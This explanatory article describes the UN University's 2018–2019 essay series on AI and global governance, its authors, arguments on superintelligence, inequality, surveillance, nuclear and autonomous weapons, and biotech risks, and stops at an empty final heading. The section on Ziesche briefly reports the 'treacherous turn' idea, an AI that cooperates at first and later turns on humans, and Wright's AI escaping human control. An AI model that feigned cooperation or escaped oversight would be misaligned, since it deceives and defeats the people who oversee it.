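# The United Nations University's AI &amp; Global Governance Essays

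## What was the platform, and who wrote for it?

"AI & Global Governance" was a series of short essays on artificial intelligence (AI) and international cooperation. The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), a think tank in New York, ran it on its website from October 2018 to September 2019 and called it a platform. It included at least 22 pieces by UN officials, a Brazilian diplomat, computer scientists, philosophers and the staff of policy institutes, on topics as varied as nuclear deterrence, home HIV tests and the taxation of technology firms. Most of the essays reflected a concern about whether the multilateral system (the treaties and international bodies, with the UN at the centre, through which states act together) could do much about a technology that private companies and a few powerful states were building.

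The contributors wrote more than three years before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. In December 2018, one of them called for an international panel of AI experts. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, though not necessarily because of that call.

### From a symposium to a platform

The United Nations University (UNU) is the UN's academic arm, a group of research institutes headquartered in Tokyo. The platform opened with the essay *AI & Global Governance* (Cockayne and Pauwels, 2018), which described UNU's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) as an independent think tank within the UN system. James Cockayne directed the university's New York office. Eleonore Pauwels, who led the platform, was UNU-CPR's research fellow on emerging cybertechnologies. She was a former European Commission official and had joined from the Woodrow Wilson International Center for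 Scholars, an American research institute.

The centre had taken up AI some months earlier. On 22 June 2018 it held a day-long symposium with the International Peace Institute, a think tank across the road from UN headquarters. The institute's agenda, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists five sessions, ranging from the AI race and its dangers for peace, through inequality, public policy and human rights, to the institutions that might govern the technology. Greg Corrado, a Google scientist, was scheduled to give one of the two keynotes. The programme also listed speakers from Microsoft, IBM and the diplomatic missions of Finland, India, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Two other speakers, David Li of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, later wrote for the platform.

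In *The Ethical Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence*, Pauwels (2018) described what she had taken from the day. She estimated that about 0.004% of humanity, or some 300,000 people, had the knowledge and power to build AI that might decide who gets a job or an insurance policy, and that most of them were born in rich societies. She feared that everyone else could end up controlled by technical systems whose design they had not fully understood. Part of her remedy was what Li called "AI from the street", in which people in many places would learn to turn their own data and ideas into AI. The phrase reappeared, slightly altered, in the launch essay.

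In September 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued his Strategy on New Technologies, an internal plan for how the UN system would use such technologies and help keep them in line with the UN Charter's values. In it he gave UNU a mandate that, Cockayne and Pauwels wrote, had "spurred on" the platform. That wording fits the dates, because by September the centre already had its research fellow and had held its symposium, so the strategy gave official backing to work under way.

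The launch essay, published on 14 October 2018, began with the question "Will the multilateral system survive artificial intelligence (AI)?" Cockayne and Pauwels reasoned that AI might either concentrate power over information in a few hands or spread it, and that either outcome would change people's trust in their national institutions, states' trust in one another, and trust in the rules-based order. They also saw signs that states were starting an AI arms race. By their count, at least four of the Security Council's five permanent members had made AI central to their grand strategies. They took that claim almost word for word from the June agenda, and neither text lists the countries.

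They then asked contributors to consider what kind of competition AI would set off between political systems, and whether national and international bodies knew enough to discuss it usefully. They also asked how governments could give companies the regulatory certainty to work on disease and hunger while leaving the affected communities some say, or even control. For the UN itself, they asked what role, "if any", a system made of states could have. In *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2018), published by the World Economic Forum the same month, Pauwels wrote more bluntly that the UN was in many ways badly placed to govern AI, and that big companies and powerful states might see little value in multilateral approaches to technologies they regarded as lucrative and proprietary.

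Cockayne and Pauwels had the modest hope that the essays would help member states and UN agencies "consider their own roles". The launch essay contains no plan for agreed recommendations or for a report to any UN body.

The United Nations University gave the platform three themes on its web magazine, Our World. "AI and the global order" covered shifts in power between states and how international institutions respond. "The governance of AI" covered rules and frameworks that might limit harm and widen the benefits. "The mapping of AI futures" covered scenarios and the tensions between those who design, pay for, deploy and govern AI. The editors seem to have applied these labels loosely. *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance* (Cihon, 2019) appeared on UNU-CPR's original site under a different label, "United Nations in the Era of AI".

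### Short, signed and unofficial

A typical essay was between 700 and 1,400 words long. It ended with a short biography of the author and a disclaimer that the opinions were the author's and did not necessarily reflect those of UNU-CPR, the university or its partners. Even an essay by a UN official was therefore not a statement of UN policy. Some contributors added a second disclaimer about an employer. Jason Pielemeier, who wrote *The Advantages of Applying the International Human Rights Framework to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), added that nobody should attribute his views to the Global Network Initiative, where he was policy director. Kong, Burzynski and Weber (2019), in *How Should UN Agencies Respond to AI and Big Data*, said much the same about UNAIDS, the UN's HIV/AIDS programme, where Burzynski was a senior adviser.

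A fair number of the essays drew on earlier work or also appeared elsewhere. Pielemeier developed remarks from a workshop, and Cihon drew on a longer report of his own. EuroNews had already run Masood and Waehlisch's (2019) *Robots Will Not Only Wage Future Wars but also Future Peace*, while Kong and her co-authors published jointly with The Global, a blog of the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Bryson's (2018) *No One Should Trust AI* appeared two weeks later on the blog of the World Summit AI conference. Our World also reprinted many of the essays, often a few days after they first came out, so the dates given for them differ slightly.

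One essay was reprinted with a different byline. *AI for Mass Flourishing*, on the university's main site, lists only Li (2018), while the Our World version, *Artificial Intelligence for Mass Flourishing*, lists Li and Pauwels (2018). The joint byline is probably correct, because the essay's passage on a "social license for AI" matches, nearly word for word, one that Pauwels had published in July.

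### The promise of diversity

Cockayne and Pauwels had promised "a diversity of perspectives" from people who run leading AI research programmes and corporate labs, people who study AI in humanitarian work, and people who foster AI "from the streets". Besides Cockayne and Pauwels, 27 people wrote for the platform. Eleven studied or had their main post at a university or business school. Nine worked for think tanks and other non-profit groups, five for UN bodies, one for a consultancy, and Li for his innovation lab.

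Li provided the view from the streets. At least one contributor, Nitzberg, came from a research programme and co-wrote a proposal for a charter of rights (Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2018), in *A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution*). Humanitarian work is harder to find among the essays. Ziesche had done such work for the UN, but his essay, *A Seat at the Negotiating Table for AI?* (2019), was about whether AI systems might one day take part in government.

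The platform plainly failed to bring in the corporate labs. Google, Microsoft and IBM had all been on the June programme, but nobody from any of them wrote an essay. Nitzberg and Esposito had posts at small technology companies, but the essay advising multinationals on AI ethics, *The Role of Global Corporations in AI Ethics* (West, 2018), came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

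Nearly as few authors came from governments. The only diplomat was Garcia (2019), a Brazilian who was then an adviser in the office of the President of the General Assembly and who wrote *When Autonomous Weapons Meet Diplomacy*. None of the four diplomats on the June programme contributed. The other UN authors came from the political affairs department, UNAIDS and the UN's crime research institute, where Odhran James McCarthy wrote *Turning the Tide on Crime with Predictive Policing* (2019).

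Of the 22 authors outside the UN, 19 worked or studied mainly in North America or Europe, and the other three were in Shenzhen, Hong Kong and the Maldives. No author had a post at an institution in Africa or Latin America. Two researchers at One Earth Future, an American foundation, wrote the essay about AI in Africa. An author's employer is a rough guide to their origins and knowledge, as Garcia's case shows. Still, Pauwels had complained in July that AI was in the hands of a few people from "societies of abundance", and most of her contributors worked in such societies.

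The contributors differed more in their opinions than in where they were based. Bryson wanted no AI system ever to count as a legal person, while Ziesche thought the UN should look into the idea. Pielemeier recommended human rights law as a ready-made framework for AI. Five months later, Canca (2019) objected in *Human Rights and AI Ethics* that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives no guidance when two rights conflict. The other contributors from policy institutes wrote about institutions and strategy: Rohinton Medhora (2018) in *Three Paths Towards a Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Miailhe (2018) in *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, and Boulanin (2018) in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*. Wright (2018) wrote about the same subjects from a background in neuroscience and medicine in *Three Distinct AI Challenges for the UN*.

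The table uses the dates on the United Nations University's main site. For five of the essays, the authors' positions come from Our World, where the university gave each author's institution but not always a job title.

| Date | Author | Post at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Oct 2018 | James Cockayne, Eleonore Pauwels | Director, UNU office in New York; research fellow, UNU-CPR | Launch of the platform |
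| 15 Oct 2018 | Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg, Mark Esposito | Hult International Business School; Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley; Nexus FrontierTech and Hult | A charter of rights for AI |
| 15 Oct 2018 | David Danks | Carnegie Mellon University | AI, robots and human relationships |
| 15 Oct 2018 | David Li | Executive director, Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab | Grassroots AI |
| 28 Oct 2018 | Darrell West | Vice president, Brookings Institution | Ethics inside corporations |
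| 28 Oct 2018 | Rohinton Medhora | President, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Canada | Ethics, tax and development |
| 28 Oct 2018 | Tess Posner | AI4ALL, an education non-profit | Equity in AI |
| 13 Nov 2018 | Daniel Wagner | Country Risk Solutions, a consultancy | AI and the world economy |
| 13 Nov 2018 | Joanna Bryson | Associate professor of computing, University of Bath | Accountability in place of trust |
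| 7 Dec 2018 | Yujia He | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Uneven gains from growth |
| 7 Dec 2018 | Nicholas Wright | Affiliated scholar, Georgetown University Medical Center | Superintelligence, jobs, digital authoritarianism |
| 7 Dec 2018 | Vincent Boulanin | Senior researcher, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | AI and nuclear stability |
| 20 Dec 2018 | Nicolas Miailhe | Co-founder, The Future Society | An intergovernmental panel on AI |
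| 16 Jan 2019 | Clayton Besaw, John Filitz | One Earth Future | AI and weak states in Africa |
| 26 Feb 2019 | Odhran James McCarthy | Project officer, UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute | Predictive policing |
| 26 Feb 2019 | Jason Pielemeier | Policy director, Global Network Initiative | Human rights law as a framework |
| 23 Apr 2019 | Daanish Masood, Martin Waehlisch | Political affairs officers, UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs | AI for preventing conflict |
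| 8 Jul 2019 | Peter Cihon | Research affiliate, Center for the Governance of AI, Oxford | Technical standards |
| 19 Jul 2019 | Cansu Canca | Founder and director, AI Ethics Lab | Limits of human rights as ethics |
| 2 Aug 2019 | Soenke Ziesche | Senior researcher, Maldives National University | AI systems in governance |
| 21 Aug 2019 | Eugenio Garcia | Senior adviser, Office of the President of the UN General Assembly | Autonomous weapons |
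| 4 Sep 2019 | Jolene Yiqiao Kong, Richard Burzynski, Cynthia Weber | MA student, Geneva Graduate Institute; senior adviser, UNAIDS; professor, University of Sussex | AI and big data in UN agencies |

### How the series ended

Thirteen of the 22 pieces appeared in the first ten weeks, before the end of 2018. Between 26 February and 8 July 2019, the platform published only the article that EuroNews had already run. Pauwels had other work in those months. The United Nations University's *Artificial intelligence* page has an entry from 1 May 2019 for a UNU-CPR project on AI convergence, her term for the combination of AI with other technologies. Five more essays followed over the summer, ending with one by Kong and colleagues on 4 September 2019.

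UNU-CPR seems to have let the platform lapse without an announcement. It is unclear when Pauwels left, but the biography under Our World's copy of the launch essay, the United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance*, says she "was" the research fellow. There is little evidence for the 2020 date sometimes given for the platform. By 2021 the centre's blog had turned to refugees, deforestation and modern slavery, and none of the ten posts that the United Nations University lists there from January to November is about AI.

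The centre later returned to the subject. Its current AI page, *Governance of AI*, lists reports, working papers and commentary from 2023 to 2026. It does not list the 2018 and 2019 essays, which are still on the university's website.

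## What futures and dangers did the essays describe?

Wright thought that discussions of AI lumped together too many worries, from unemployed Uber drivers to machines that exterminate humanity. In December 2018 he sorted them into three challenges: superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence), upheaval in how economies produce goods and services, and a contest between liberal democracy and what he called "digital authoritarianism". He wrote that failure on any of them would be catastrophic. Most of what the other contributors feared fits somewhere in his list, although he treated warfare as one industry among several, while two of the platform's essays were devoted to weapons.

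All of these essays are arguments and sketches. None is a worked-out scenario with dates or probabilities, and their few firm numbers about the future came from outside sources, such as an accounting firm's estimate of what AI would add to the world economy. Later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) were more specific in *AI 2027*, which described the coming years period by period, with two alternative endings, because they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague". Readers can compare that story with events as they happen, but they mostly have to judge the 2018 and 2019 essays by their reasoning.

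### Superintelligence

Wright used "singularity" for the idea that accelerating technological progress will create an AI that exceeds human intelligence and escapes human control. Such an AI might destroy humanity, deliberately or not, or it might bring an era of plenty. He thought the singularity was "likely at least a couple decades away" but might happen this century. Because nobody knew when, how or whether it would happen, he saw limits to how much anyone could sensibly plan for it.

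Wright looked for guidance to nuclear weapons, an earlier technology that could wipe out humanity. Avoiding nuclear war had taken careful management and luck. Efforts to stop the weapons from spreading had largely succeeded, but they had not stopped North Korea. Wright doubted that anyone could persuade Russian, Chinese or American leaders to halt AI programmes that they considered vital to their security. He concluded that states would have to manage the danger within the existing international order, and that their best efforts would be "grossly imperfect".

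He called the nuclear analogy imperfect too, without explaining where it fails. One difference, which follows from his own essay, is that diplomats who negotiated over nuclear weapons knew what the weapons were and did, while nobody could tell him what form superintelligence would take. Another is that private companies build much of the most advanced AI, but Wright asked only about persuading national leaders. The comparison has remained popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field for lessons about governing AI.

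Wright was less troubled by Henry Kissinger's worry that AI might come to explain the world better than people could and leave them unable to make sense of it. Wright wrote that people had survived learning from Darwin that they were "just hairless apes", and that they would survive this too. Masood and Waehlisch, the two UN political officers, dismissed existential risk.

Ziesche began by asking whether AI would govern or be governed. He described two scenarios, which might follow one another. In one, people and their institutions decide what rights and responsibilities AI systems have. In the other, AI systems become so intelligent and powerful that they dictate the rules.

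Ziesche argued for bringing AI systems into government partly on moral grounds. Legal scholars were already discussing whether an algorithm could own property or enter into contracts, and he thought the natural next question was whether AI systems should have a seat in governing institutions. He argued that regimes that excluded whole human communities had eventually fallen, and that AI systems might soon form such a community. The parallel is weak because he gave no evidence that AI systems would have interests of their own for exclusion to harm. His practical argument was that people reason badly and politicians think in the short term, as the lack of drastic action on climate change showed, whereas many researchers expected AI to be thoroughly rational. Ziesche recognised that a rational system could still pursue the wrong ends, and he urged international bodies to give priority to the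 "value-loading problem", the difficulty of making an AI system pursue human values that people themselves can hardly define.

The first of Ziesche's two proposals was for treaties to restrain an AI race, with a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify compliance. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but Ziesche did not say what AI inspectors would measure, and a trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy.

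The second was that the UN should consider what roles advanced AI systems might have in governance, as tools for its development goals and possibly as participants with moral status. Ziesche suggested that leaving them out could be a new form of speciesism, or prejudice against other kinds of being. He then nearly withdrew the idea, because an AI system more intelligent than humans might cooperate at first and turn on them later, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". If that is possible, a system's good conduct in negotiations proves very little, and people would be least able to judge the systems that could best argue for their own inclusion. Ziesche asked only for careful consideration of the question.

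He called the timescale for AI progress unknown and thought it better to start the debate early. Wright's phrase, taken literally, puts the earliest date for superintelligence at about 2038. By late 2026 some forecasters expected much faster progress. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of its authors thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best human team without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

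Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. METR's estimate is rough, since it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

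Wright's minimum of two decades before an uncontrollable superintelligence now looks too long. An AI system that outperforms every expert is not quite what he had in mind, but his minimum can hold only if these forecasts are badly wrong or progress slows sharply soon after 2027. His question about whether leaders would agree to stop is still relevant, because Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

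### Work and wealth

Wright was fairly calm about AI's effect on the economy. Self-driving cars would put Uber drivers out of work, much as Amazon had eliminated many jobs in shops. Health care made up about 18% of the US economy, but its rules and institutions made it "as nimble as a supertanker". He saw little sign so far that AI would have a bigger impact than the industrial revolution or the internet, and he recommended familiar remedies such as welfare and retraining.

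This is odd comfort, given how disruptive the industrial revolution was. Wright himself pointed out that states created welfare systems to cope with it, and that failures to manage social dislocation upset the global order in the twentieth century. He also warned that military AI might set off arms races "unlike the world has ever witnessed", which is hard to reconcile with his view that AI would be one more technological change among many.

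Wagner (2018), in *How Artificial Intelligence is Changing the Global Economy*, was more worried about who would gain. He argued that businesses using AI were pulling ahead and that those at the bottom had less and less chance of catching up. He expected a similar gap to grow between countries. Most of the larger economies had announced their AI initiatives only in 2017 and 2018, and Wagner expected the few with the most money and talent to control the most advanced systems. Their companies would lead world markets and their armed forces would have the best weapons. He thought the outcome could be "the greatest concentration of resources and power the world has ever known", though he allowed that these countries might also act as guardians of AI and fund it for the long term.

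Wagner also doubted the conventional view that AI would keep favouring skilled workers. He thought AI-powered robots would likely displace more and more doctors, architects and even computer programmers. He gave no figures for any of this. An early advantage could plausibly lead to a bigger one, but he did not consider what might narrow the gap, such as the grassroots AI that Li advocated on the same platform.

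Rohinton Medhora also wrote about development, but Yujia He (2018) gave the most detailed account of unequal gains, in *Developing Resilient Economies in the Age of AI*. The essay cited an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, but also an International Monetary Fund working paper which found that automation would probably lower real wages and increase inequality. Emerging economies would face these changes with poorer digital networks, fewer skills and less money for research. Foxconn, a supplier to Apple and Samsung, had reportedly already replaced 60,000 factory workers with robots.

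Yujia He took China as a test case. By 2017 it had 592 AI firms, almost a quarter of the world's total, and its digital economy had created 2.8 million jobs in 2016. Government spending on broadband had helped farmers sell online. Schools and companies were working together on AI courses, and about 40 high schools were about to try a new AI textbook.

Sixty-five percent of China's migrant workers had no formal contract in 2016, and some of the couriers and parcel sorters on whom online shopping relied earned as little as $300 a month. Even new jobs, such as labelling images to train AI, were precarious. Companies outsourced the labelling to workers and students in emerging economies, at between a tenth and a half of what it would cost in the United States. One Chinese team of fewer than 100 people could label 60,000 images in a week. Better AI might soon need no such labels, and the labellers'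 training would then be worth little.

China is an awkward model for poorer countries because few of them have a domestic market or state budget close to the size of China's. Since 2015, China had outspent the United States on 5G mobile networks by $24 billion. The essay proposed a UN-led arrangement to help with money, technical advice and training, in which trade unions and researchers would have a say alongside governments and companies.

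UN officials still issue the same warning. Rebeca Grynspan, head of the UN's trade and development body, said in 2025 in GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design* that the poorest countries risked exclusion from the AI revolution unless governments acted deliberately. She noted that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on debt service than on health or education. Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026) reports that UN officials and other leaders at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 again called for multilateral rules to bring AI's benefits to developing nations.

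### Digital authoritarianism

Wright's third challenge was political. Until recently, he wrote, oppressive governments had mostly stayed poor while democracies prospered. AI offered large industrial states a way to make their citizens rich while keeping rigid control over them. China was building such a system, and its censorship and surveillance had not stalled its economy. It was also selling the tools abroad, he wrote, including censorship technology for Sri Lanka and surveillance equipment for Ethiopia, Iran, Russia, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

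He thought this would make the UN's human rights work harder because surveillance is a dual-use technology. The same cameras and databases can help catch thieves or track a minority, so a government can plausibly deny the harmful use. When the UN reported on the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, China replied that the allegations were untrue and that its measures kept the peace.

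Wright's evidence that AI helps governments control people is stronger than his evidence that it helps make countries rich. China's economy had grown quickly under one-party rule for decades before AI mattered much, so its prosperity does not show that AI made the difference. The list of customers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wright described a system for big, industrially sophisticated states, and Ethiopia, Zambia and Zimbabwe did not fit that description. A government can buy cameras without getting the economic growth that was supposed to make the model attractive.

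He thought outsiders could do very little to change China's course, but they could keep the rivalry from escalating, above all between China and the United States. He added that democracies should limit the mass use of data on their own populations by both technology companies and the state.

*AI in Africa is a Double-Edged Sword* (Besaw and Filitz, 2019) looked at what similar tools might do in weak states. Africa's median age was 19.5, its cities were growing fast, and its governments were struggling to provide services. The essay distinguished "positive AI", used for broad social benefit, from "negative AI", used for division, suppression or violence. Start-ups in Ghana and Nigeria were already using AI to make up for a shortage of doctors, and others in Kenya and Nigeria were working on farm planning and public transport.

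The essays' examples of harmful AI use involved both rebels and governments. A supporter of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, might fake a recording of an official to stir up religious conflict. Zimbabwe's government, with Chinese help, had begun collecting images of people's faces for facial recognition. AI-powered drones and automated small arms might also make violence cheaper for everyone.

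Besaw and Filitz proposed a common framework for governing internet technologies, a larger role for African experts, and training in digital forensics so that officials could expose and remove fakes. The training works only where the government is honest, because officials who want to silence opponents could use the same power to call a genuine recording a fake. Their own example of Zimbabwe shows why this matters. They admitted that their plan would be hard to carry out.

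More recent writers describe a similar imbalance. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, found that the continent is more exposed to AI's harms and has limited infrastructure and influence, and argued that global governance alone would not be enough. The rivalry that Wright described has also reached Africa, where, according to Okolo (2026) in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, China and the United States compete for influence through different approaches to building AI skills and capacity.

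### Nuclear deterrence

Boulanin noted that states were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which does not cover nuclear arms. He wrote of a "convergence" of AI and nuclear weapons, similar to the AI convergence that Pauwels described in biotechnology and other fields.

AI has been linked to nuclear weapons since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to use early forms of it to detect threats, plan the transmission of launch orders and guide missiles. Both were reluctant to let it decide whether to launch. Only the Soviet Union pursued a fully automated command system, known as the Dead Hand, and it intended to use the system only if an attack wiped out its nuclear command.

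Boulanin did not expect newer AI to transform nuclear strategy in the near term, because it mostly extended existing uses. Nuclear forces were also slow to adopt anything new (the US military allegedly still used eight-inch floppy disks), and they would struggle to test and certify machine-learning systems whose workings nobody could fully inspect. He also thought AI could not yet threaten a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Some experts feared that swarms of underwater drones would find the submarines on which that ability often depends, but he considered this very theoretical.

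Even so, AI could raise or lower the risk of war. Better information might give leaders more time and make miscalculation less likely, and it might help inspectors verify arms control agreements. But a state that believed its rival had gained an advantage from AI might put its forces on higher alert, abandon a promise not to strike first, or automate more of its own launch process. Boulanin thought that suspicion alone could prompt such steps. This weakens the reassurance in the first half of his essay, because slow adoption offers little protection if the other side does not believe it is slow. He also recalled the false alarm of 1983, when Soviet early warning systems reported an American attack.

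His remedies were mostly old ones: no-first-use policies, lower alert levels and more openness about modernisation. His institute, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), later published *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. According to that paper, states generally agree that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but not on what that means or how to put it into practice.

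### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Garcia wrote about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He acknowledged that they could clear mines, go where soldiers could not, and cost less. But they could also malfunction, be hacked or end up with terrorist groups, and they might act so fast that a false alarm led to a battle before a commander could call them back. He doubted that a machine could understand a situation well enough to judge whether an attack was proportionate, as the laws of war require.

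Better engineering might resolve some of these objections, but not Garcia's objection to handing the moral burden of killing to a machine. He thought this would be wrong even if robots were more accurate than soldiers and spared civilians, and he feared that war would become easier to choose.

States had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the CCW since 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts had met since 2017. Decisions needed consensus. In August 2019, Garcia called progress slow. States agreed that the law of armed conflict applied to these weapons, but not on how to define them or what to prohibit. He listed several possible outcomes: more talks with no decision, a political declaration, a code of conduct, or a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. He took hope from the example of chemical weapons, which armies had once used and the international community now condemns.

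Seven years later, the talks have produced a lot of text but no treaty. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, described growing support for a two-tier approach, in which states would ban weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and restrict the rest. Most states also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about whether existing law already requires such control. They also disagreed about whether to include the word "lethal" in the description. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, while most others feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property.

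In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations. At the decisive conference in November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not commit to binding rules. Around 100 countries had wanted such rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Of the outcomes Garcia listed, this is closest to more talks with no decision. Brazil, his own country, was one of seven that had proposed opening negotiations.

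It has become harder to define autonomous weapons as those that operate without a human. Simon Adams, a human rights scholar, told Inter Press Service in *Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that no country had openly admitted to using a weapon that kills with no person involved in the decision. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used to some extent. Nick Mottern, who campaigns for a ban on armed drones, told Inter Press Service that armies will always claim a human is in charge, even when AI has found the target, picked the weapon and prepared the decision. A treaty that requires human control would have to specify how much of that work a person must do.

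States that want a treaty sooner could take the issue to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the conventions on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues found that most still preferred Geneva in 2025. A treaty made elsewhere would bind only the countries that joined it, and the big arms producers that resisted binding rules in November would probably stay out.

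## Why did the platform's leader warn about AI combined with biotechnology?

Pauwels thought AI mattered most in combination with other technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN*, a summer 2018 Global Observatory interview with her and David Li, she called AI "just a form of enhanced computation" and said its convergence with other fields was the most interesting thing about it. She had in mind biotechnology, genomics (the study of whole sets of genes), neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the brain), cyber tools, robotics and manufacturing.

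She developed the idea in three texts during the platform's first seven months. In her World Economic Forum article of October 2018, she listed convergence as one of three challenges for the UN, alongside forged videos and a race for personal data. It was the main subject of her December article in the United Nations magazine UN Chronicle (2018). She discussed it at greatest length in *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (2019), a 76-page report that UNU-CPR published on 29 April 2019.

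Pauwels had worked on the subject before she led the platform. She had spent ten years at the Wilson Center, according to *Eleonore Pauwels*, a profile by the American Social Science Research Council. The footnotes of SIPRI's *BIO PLUS X* (2019), a study of biotechnology and other new technologies, list briefs that she wrote there in 2016 and 2017 on cyberattacks against biotech firms, networked laboratories, and the rivalry between the United States and China over genomics. Health-security researchers were making a similar case at the time. *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, a review from 2017, argued that neither health experts nor individual countries could manage such combined dangers alone.

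The platform's guest authors wrote little about AI combined with biotechnology. Convergence was not among the platform's three themes, and the United Nations University mentioned it only as one of Pauwels's areas of expertise. Boulanin used the term "convergence" when discussing nuclear weapons, but no guest devoted an essay to biological weapons.

### The argument and the benefits

Pauwels wrote that computer scientists were building algorithms that found patterns in huge amounts of data, while geneticists and neuroscientists were turning genes and brain activity into data for such algorithms to read. The resulting tools were spreading to many people and groups beyond any state's control. Developers, users and hackers now shared a moral responsibility that had once belonged to governments, and she called this "atomized responsibility". She concluded that the UN, which works between states,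 had few means of foreseeing or preventing the new dangers.

There was good evidence in 2019 that the technologies were merging. SIPRI described how machine learning was helping researchers work out what genes do. Scientists could already run experiments in "cloud laboratories", where robots carry out instructions sent over the internet. One American company offered more than 60 kinds of task. In 2018 the US military's research agency had hired two firms to improve biological engineering by analysing data from robotic labs. It was less clear how much this would achieve. In 2017 Pauwels herself had written, with a co-author, of "pervasive uncertainty" about how well machine learning would draw conclusions from biological data.

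She also saw large benefits. In her United Nations article, she wrote that algorithms were diagnosing eye disease in parts of rural India with few specialists, and that drones were carrying vaccines to African hospitals. The World Bank was working with Microsoft, Google and Amazon on a system to detect when a food crisis was about to become a famine. A UN team was using machine learning to study how extremist violence affected hate speech online.

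Pauwels was inconsistent about how developed these benefits were. In the Global Observatory interview, she said that many such uses, for example in medicine, were "at the idea stage or very early". A few months later, she wrote that once unimaginable abilities to avert crises "are now real". The earlier description fits her examples better, since several were trials or systems still in development.

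### The case of a biological attack

Pauwels gave her most detailed warning in *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli* (2019), a World Economic Forum article about her report. In its scenario, attackers sabotage the software behind automated drug production and contaminate stocks of medicine. They use remotely operated laboratories to produce a drug-resistant germ, then release it. Finally, they flood social media with warnings about contaminated antibiotics, which frighten and confuse people who are ill. Pauwels expected such an attack to cause deaths and economic losses, but thought the worst damage would be to people's trust in governments, hospitals and laboratories.

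She called this "a likely scenario" but didn't give a probability or explain why it was likely. An attempt would succeed only if all four stages worked. Even if each stage had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole attempt would succeed only about 6% of the time. The scenario is more useful as an illustration of how several weaknesses might combine than as a forecast.

The stages also differ in how much evidence supported them, and sabotage had the most. Researchers had just shown that AI-driven malware could add false tumours to hospital scans and deceive skilled doctors. Pauwels called this "data-poisoning", a term that computer scientists usually keep for corrupting the data from which an AI system learns. Fouad (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, describes a real disruption in 2017, when the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck, cost it an estimated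 $670 million and caused shortages of a vaccine. NotPetya spread automatically and had not singled Merck out, so malware could seriously disrupt medicine even if it didn't use AI and its makers had no interest in biology.

There was much less evidence that AI would help attackers make the germ. SIPRI accepted that AI could, at least in theory, make it easier to develop dangerous biological agents, but found that most terrorist groups lacked the expertise to turn a digital design into a working virus and then produce it in quantity. It also discussed weapons designed to harm only people with certain genes, and judged that these might not be an urgent risk because most attackers would choose something simpler, such as a gun or poison. SIPRI was not a fully independent check on Pauwels, because it cited one of her briefs for the claim that machine learning could help someone make a pathogen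 more harmful.

Fouad, a scholar of international politics, objected to this style of warning, arguing that writers on "cyberbiosecurity", the field concerned with cyber threats to biology, relied on imagined catastrophes that had no precedent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hackers repeatedly attacked hospitals and vaccine developers, but none of the attacks on vaccine research crippled it. Older predictions of cyberwar on the scale of a nuclear disaster had not come true either, which counts against Pauwels's description of data attacks as "the nuclear weapon of the 21st century".

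Fouad also feared that alarm would lead governments to treat genetic data as a military secret. Scientists had developed Covid-19 tests and vaccines quickly because others shared such data openly. This criticism applies less to Pauwels, who wanted countries to study the threats together and thought states could not solve the problem alone. The lack of a past catastrophe is only limited reassurance, because the technology is changing quickly.

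### What later research found

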